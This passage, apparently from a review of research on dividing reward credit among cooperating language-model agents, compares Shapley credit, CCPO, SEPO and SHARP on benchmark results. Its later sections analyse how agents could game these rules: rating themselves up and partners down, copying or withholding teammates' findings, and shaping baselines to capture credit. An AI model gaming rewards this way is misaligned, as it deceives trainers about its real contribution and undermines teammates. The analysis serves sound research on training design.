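Even so, a credit rule can't penalize behavior that the team's score doesn't penalize. In another run with Shapley credit, He and colleagues used a score that rewarded any reported pair containing an altered passage. The number of reports per run rose from 2.1 to 17.7, and precision fell from 33% to 12%. A third score made a report worthwhile only if it was more than one-third likely to be correct. Precision rose from 28% to around 50%, but the agents also stopped making some correct reports.

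### Copying and citing in the audit

Agents in the audit can post messages for each other before they submit their reports. Shapley credit weakens the incentive to copy, because agents that report the same finding split its value. He and his colleagues say it removes the incentive, but an agent that copies a correct report still gets half its value, where it would otherwise get nothing.

The citation adjustment rewards agents for helping others by giving half of any agent's positive share to the agents whose messages it cited. Suppose only A finds a contradiction, which is worth 8 points to the team. If A keeps it private until the end, A's share is 8. If A posts it and B reports it too, each gets 4 points, and B gives 2 of its points to A if it cites A's message. A then has 6 points, 2 fewer than if it had kept the contradiction private, and B does better by not citing A.

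The citation rewards made little difference in a version of the audit where each agent could open only its own part of the documents. After 20 steps, Shapley credit had raised the F1 score by 3.0 points with the rewards and 2.5 points without them, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

The audit compares Shapley credit with shared and individual rewards but not with marginal contribution, which would also penalize agents for their own false reports. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) found that difference rewards did better than approximate Shapley credit on Hit@1 and Hit@3, which measure whether the right item is ranked first or in the top three, and about the same on Hit@10. Shapley credit tended to reward turns that built consensus but had little influence on the decisive reasoning steps. It was also noisier because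 the researchers sampled only some of the possible orders.

Duplicate attempts are one reason to prefer Shapley credit to marginal contribution. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) treats several attempts by one model at the same problem as a team and rewards them for covering different lines of reasoning. When two attempts follow the same successful line, Shapley credit still rewards both, but marginal contribution gives neither any credit, so training might discourage them.

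### A Thinker and a Solver

Li and colleagues tested two credit rules on their pair of models, the Thinker and the Solver. The first rule, CCPO, credits the Thinker with any improvement over the Solver's solo result. The Solver has no matching test, so its reward is

$$r_2=g\,z_{\text{joint}}+(1-g)\,z_{\text{solo}},$$

where the two z terms are the pair's result and the Solver's solo result, each rescaled by its recent average and spread. The weight g is 0.5 if the Thinker has made no difference on average, and rises if it has helped. When the benefit is only a few percentage points, g stays close to 0.5, so about half of the Solver's reward depends on how well it does without the Thinker.

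The researchers used GRPO to train the pairs on 7,500 competition mathematics problems. The table lists accuracy with a shared reward first, then with CCPO.

| Model | MATH500 | AMC23 | Gaokao 2023 | Minerva Math | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0, 61.0 | 20.0, 35.0 | 43.9, 41.6 | 13.6, 14.7 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8, 53.4 | 25.0, 35.0 | 38.7, 39.5 | 16.5, 20.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4, 77.6 | 57.5, 45.0 | 57.7, 59.7 | 24.6, 26.1 | 13.3, 10.0 |
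| Qwen3-4B | 78.0, 79.4 | 42.5, 52.5 | 58.7, 57.4 | 26.8, 27.9 | 13.3, 6.7 |

CCPO beat the shared reward in 13 of the 18 comparisons, including all four on MATH500, but most of the differences are small. On MATH500, it solved 5 to 11 more problems out of 500. Its largest gain on AMC23, 15 percentage points, is six of the 40 problems. Each figure comes from a single training run, and CCPO used more computation than the shared reward because of the extra solo attempts. With another training algorithm, GSPO, CCPO beat the shared reward in seven comparisons, lost in five and tied in three.

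CCPO's baseline may not help the Thinker at all, because GRPO already compares each attempt at a problem with the average of the other attempts. Suppose the pair gets all four attempts right, while the Solver alone gets two of four right. A shared reward treats all four of the Thinker's messages equally. CCPO subtracts a separate solo attempt from each, so the credits are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and training reinforces two messages and discourages the other two. But the solo attempts were independent of the messages, so the differences in credit are due to chance. They average out over many problems, but they add noise, which a baseline should reduce. If CCPO's gains are real, they may come more from the Solver's reward than from the Thinker's.

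Removing the Thinker at test time lowered the accuracy of three CCPO-trained pairs by 1.4 to 4.6 points, so the Solver was using the Thinker's messages. Li and colleagues did not report the same test for pairs trained on a shared reward, so it is unclear whether CCPO made the Thinker more useful than a shared reward would have.

### Agents that score themselves

Under the second rule, SEPO, the Thinker and the Solver score themselves and each other. A program first checks the answer and gives both agents +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The agents' scores then determine each one's share of the credit or blame, which changes its reward by at most 0.2. Each agent therefore earns at least 0.8 for a right answer and at most −0.8 for a wrong one.

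This limit protects against self-promotion less well than it seems. If all attempts at a problem are right, they get the same +1, which cancels when the algorithm compares them. Only the agents' scores then distinguish the attempts, so training can reward an agent for rating itself highly and its partner poorly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of scoring can be exploited, but they do not report that it happened.

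Under GSPO, SEPO beat the shared reward in six comparisons, lost in three and tied in six. When the pair combined an OLMo model with a Qwen model, SEPO reached 82.5% accuracy on AMC23, compared with 72.5% for the shared reward, but only 25.4% on Minerva Math, compared with 27.9%.

### Three agents and nine agents

Ben-Gal and Tong ran the most careful comparison and committed to their predictions beforehand. They again used a router that picks one of several answers to a school mathematics problem. They compared a shared reward with two contribution signals, using three agents and seven training runs. Average accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with the shared reward and by 3.3 and 3.4 points with the contribution signals. All four of their predictions about training failed, and one agent's performance collapsed under a contribution signal that had been less noisy than the shared reward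 in tests.

They expected a larger benefit in a team of nine, where a router that picks at random uses each agent's answer one time in nine. The other eight times, a shared reward grades the agent on another agent's answer. The contribution signal estimates whether an unpicked answer is right from how many other answers agree with it, and uses the graded answers to correct the estimate.

Each team had three untrained agents and two trainable agents, with three copies of each trainable agent. One copy learned from a shared reward, one from winner-take-all credit and one from the contribution signal. The copies started with the same weights and saw the same problems, router choices and rewards, so a lucky or unlucky team affected all three. The table shows the average change in accuracy after 500 updates, in percentage points. The number in brackets is how many copies collapsed, meaning they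 ended more than 5 points below the untrained agent.

| Learning rate | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Contribution signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 (0 of 10) | +2.1 (0 of 10) | +4.6 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 (0 of 10) | +6.5 (0 of 10) | +4.9 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 (4 of 10) | +2.4 (1 of 10) | +8.3 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00004 | −45.2 (6 of 6) | −10.9 (3 of 6) | −7.5 (3 of 6) |
| 0.00008 | −58.4 (6 of 6) | −56.0 (6 of 6) | −49.7 (5 of 6) |

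Ben-Gal and Tong had chosen the three lowest learning rates for the main test, and at those rates the contribution signal beat the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons (p = 0.000075). The best learning rate for the contribution signal was twice the best rate for the shared reward. With each signal at its best rate, the contribution signal led by 5.5 points, but the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 20.0.

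This is good evidence that reducing noise can speed up learning in a large team. It is weaker evidence for contribution credit, because winner-take-all did almost as well. The contribution signal beat winner-take-all in 21 of 30 comparisons, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.071). The random router also helped winner-take-all by removing its bias.

### A planner and its workers

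*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) tests a method called SHARP on a planner that sends subtasks, such as web searches, to worker agents. The planner and workers all run on the same Qwen3-8B model with different prompts. Each agent's reward combines the accuracy of the final answer (weight 0.9), a contribution credit (0.9) and a reward for valid tool calls (0.1).

SHARP is named after Shapley values, but it calculates a worker's marginal contribution. It hides the worker's result, has the planner answer without it, and credits the worker with the difference. The planner's contribution credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, counting negative credits as zero.

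The researchers trained the team on 5,975 questions from MuSiQue, which require combining several facts, and tested it on 200 others:

| Who receives contribution credit | Accuracy on MuSiQue |
|---|---|
| Nobody (MATPO, an earlier method) | 47.00% |
| Planner only | 47.60% |
| Workers only | 48.00% |
| Planner and workers | 50.76% |

The full gain is about seven or eight questions out of 200, and the two partial gains are only one or two questions each. SHARP also scored higher than MATPO on three other benchmarks, though by only 0.19 points on one of them, FRAMES. Calculating credit for every worker nearly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. The trained system used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100.

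SHARP reduced the share of worker calls with negative credit from 5.48% to 4.40% and raised the share with positive credit from 11.03% to 12.96%. More than 80% of calls still received no credit, which the researchers take as a sign that many could be redundant. But a call can also receive zero credit because another worker found the same fact, or because the team failed for some other reason.

A worker can receive negative credit for supplying accurate information. In one example, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker correctly reported that formal parties did not exist yet, and the planner repeated this in its answer. The benchmark's answer was "Democratic-Republican", which the planner gave when the worker's result was hidden, so the worker received negative credit.

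The planner's credit formula also discourages backups. Suppose one worker finds a fact that the planner needs. Hiding that worker's result would make the answer wrong, so the worker's credit is 1 and the planner shares in it. If the planner sends a second worker to check and that worker finds the same fact, hiding either result alone doesn't change the answer, and both credits fall to zero. The planner therefore loses its contribution credit by having the fact checked, although checking might prevent mistakes on other questions.

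### Earlier results in StarCraft

Shapley credit had a mixed record before language-model teams. In *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) trained teams of StarCraft II units, each with its own controller. A central critic estimated the team's value, and they measured how the estimate changed when they replaced some units' actions with zeros. They sampled five groups per unit at each step instead of trying every group.

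| Battle | Shapley credit | COMA | QMIX | QPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 90% | 3% | 67% | 80% |
| The same team against one extra Zealot | 20% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 60% | 15% | 90% | 72% |

These are average win rates. QMIX learns to combine the units' separate values into a team value, and QPD divides credit using the critic's gradients. The researchers suggest that their method lost the third battle because attacking the enemy's Colossus mattered more there than cooperation. They tested the method without Shapley averaging on only three maps, all easy, and the averaging helped on two of them. The large gains on the harder maps may therefore come partly from other parts of the system.

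### Room for waiting and baseline manipulation

Whether these agents could have learned to wait, or to lower their baselines, depends on how each experiment was set up.

| Experiment | Order of turns | Source of the baseline | Weights | Agents told the credit rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction audit | Agents work in parallel and choose when to post | Trainer rescores the reports without some agents | Shared | Not reported |
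| CCPO | Thinker, then Solver | Trainer runs the Solver alone | Separate | Not reported |
| SEPO | Thinker, then Solver | None; agents supply the scores | Separate | They give scores, but the effect on reward is not reported |
| Nine-agent teams | Everyone answers at once | Trainer estimates it from the other answers | Separate add-ons to one model | No; copies with different rules had the same prompt |
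| SHARP | Planner chooses when to call workers | Trainer hides a worker's result | Shared | No |
| StarCraft | Everyone moves at once | Trainer's critic replaces actions with zeros | Partly shared | No |

Agents in the nine-agent teams and the Thinker–Solver pair cannot choose their place in the order, so they cannot wait for credit. The baselines are also hard to manipulate, because they come from answers that other agents write without seeing the agent's own output. Good behaviour in these experiments is therefore no evidence of how agents would act if they could manipulate their credit.

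The audit leaves the most room for both behaviors. An agent can wait for others to post findings and then copy them, or keep its own findings private so that teammates' lists stay weaker. Shapley credit is calculated from the final lists, so teammates get the credit for whatever an agent taught them, apart from the citation payments. He et al. measured accuracy and the number of reports, which could both improve while agents shared less. Detecting this would require a record of when each agent found a contradiction and when, if ever, it told the others.

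SHARP's planner can affect the baseline through what it writes before calling a worker. If the planner has already worked out the answer, hiding the worker's result makes no difference and no agent receives contribution credit, but the same result receives full credit if the planner leaves all the reasoning to the worker. The rise in calls with positive credit could therefore mean that workers became more useful or that the planner became more dependent on them. Comparing the planner's accuracy with hidden results before and after training would help distinguish these explanations.

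Sharing weights would not prevent either habit. Suppose agent A takes credit from agent B by copying B's finding. Training reinforces A's decision to copy because A's reward rose. B's reward falls by a similar amount, but that loss counts against B's outputs, which did not cause it. Since both agents run on the same weights, they would both learn to copy.

These experiments also can't show what agents would do if they knew the credit rule and could plan around it. A training reward can only reinforce behaviour that the model happens to try, and most of these runs lasted between 40 and 500 updates on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. In experiments on moral hazard, Malenfant told five stronger models the payoffs, and two of them followed their private incentives almost exactly. However, none of the five could choose when to act or change a baseline.
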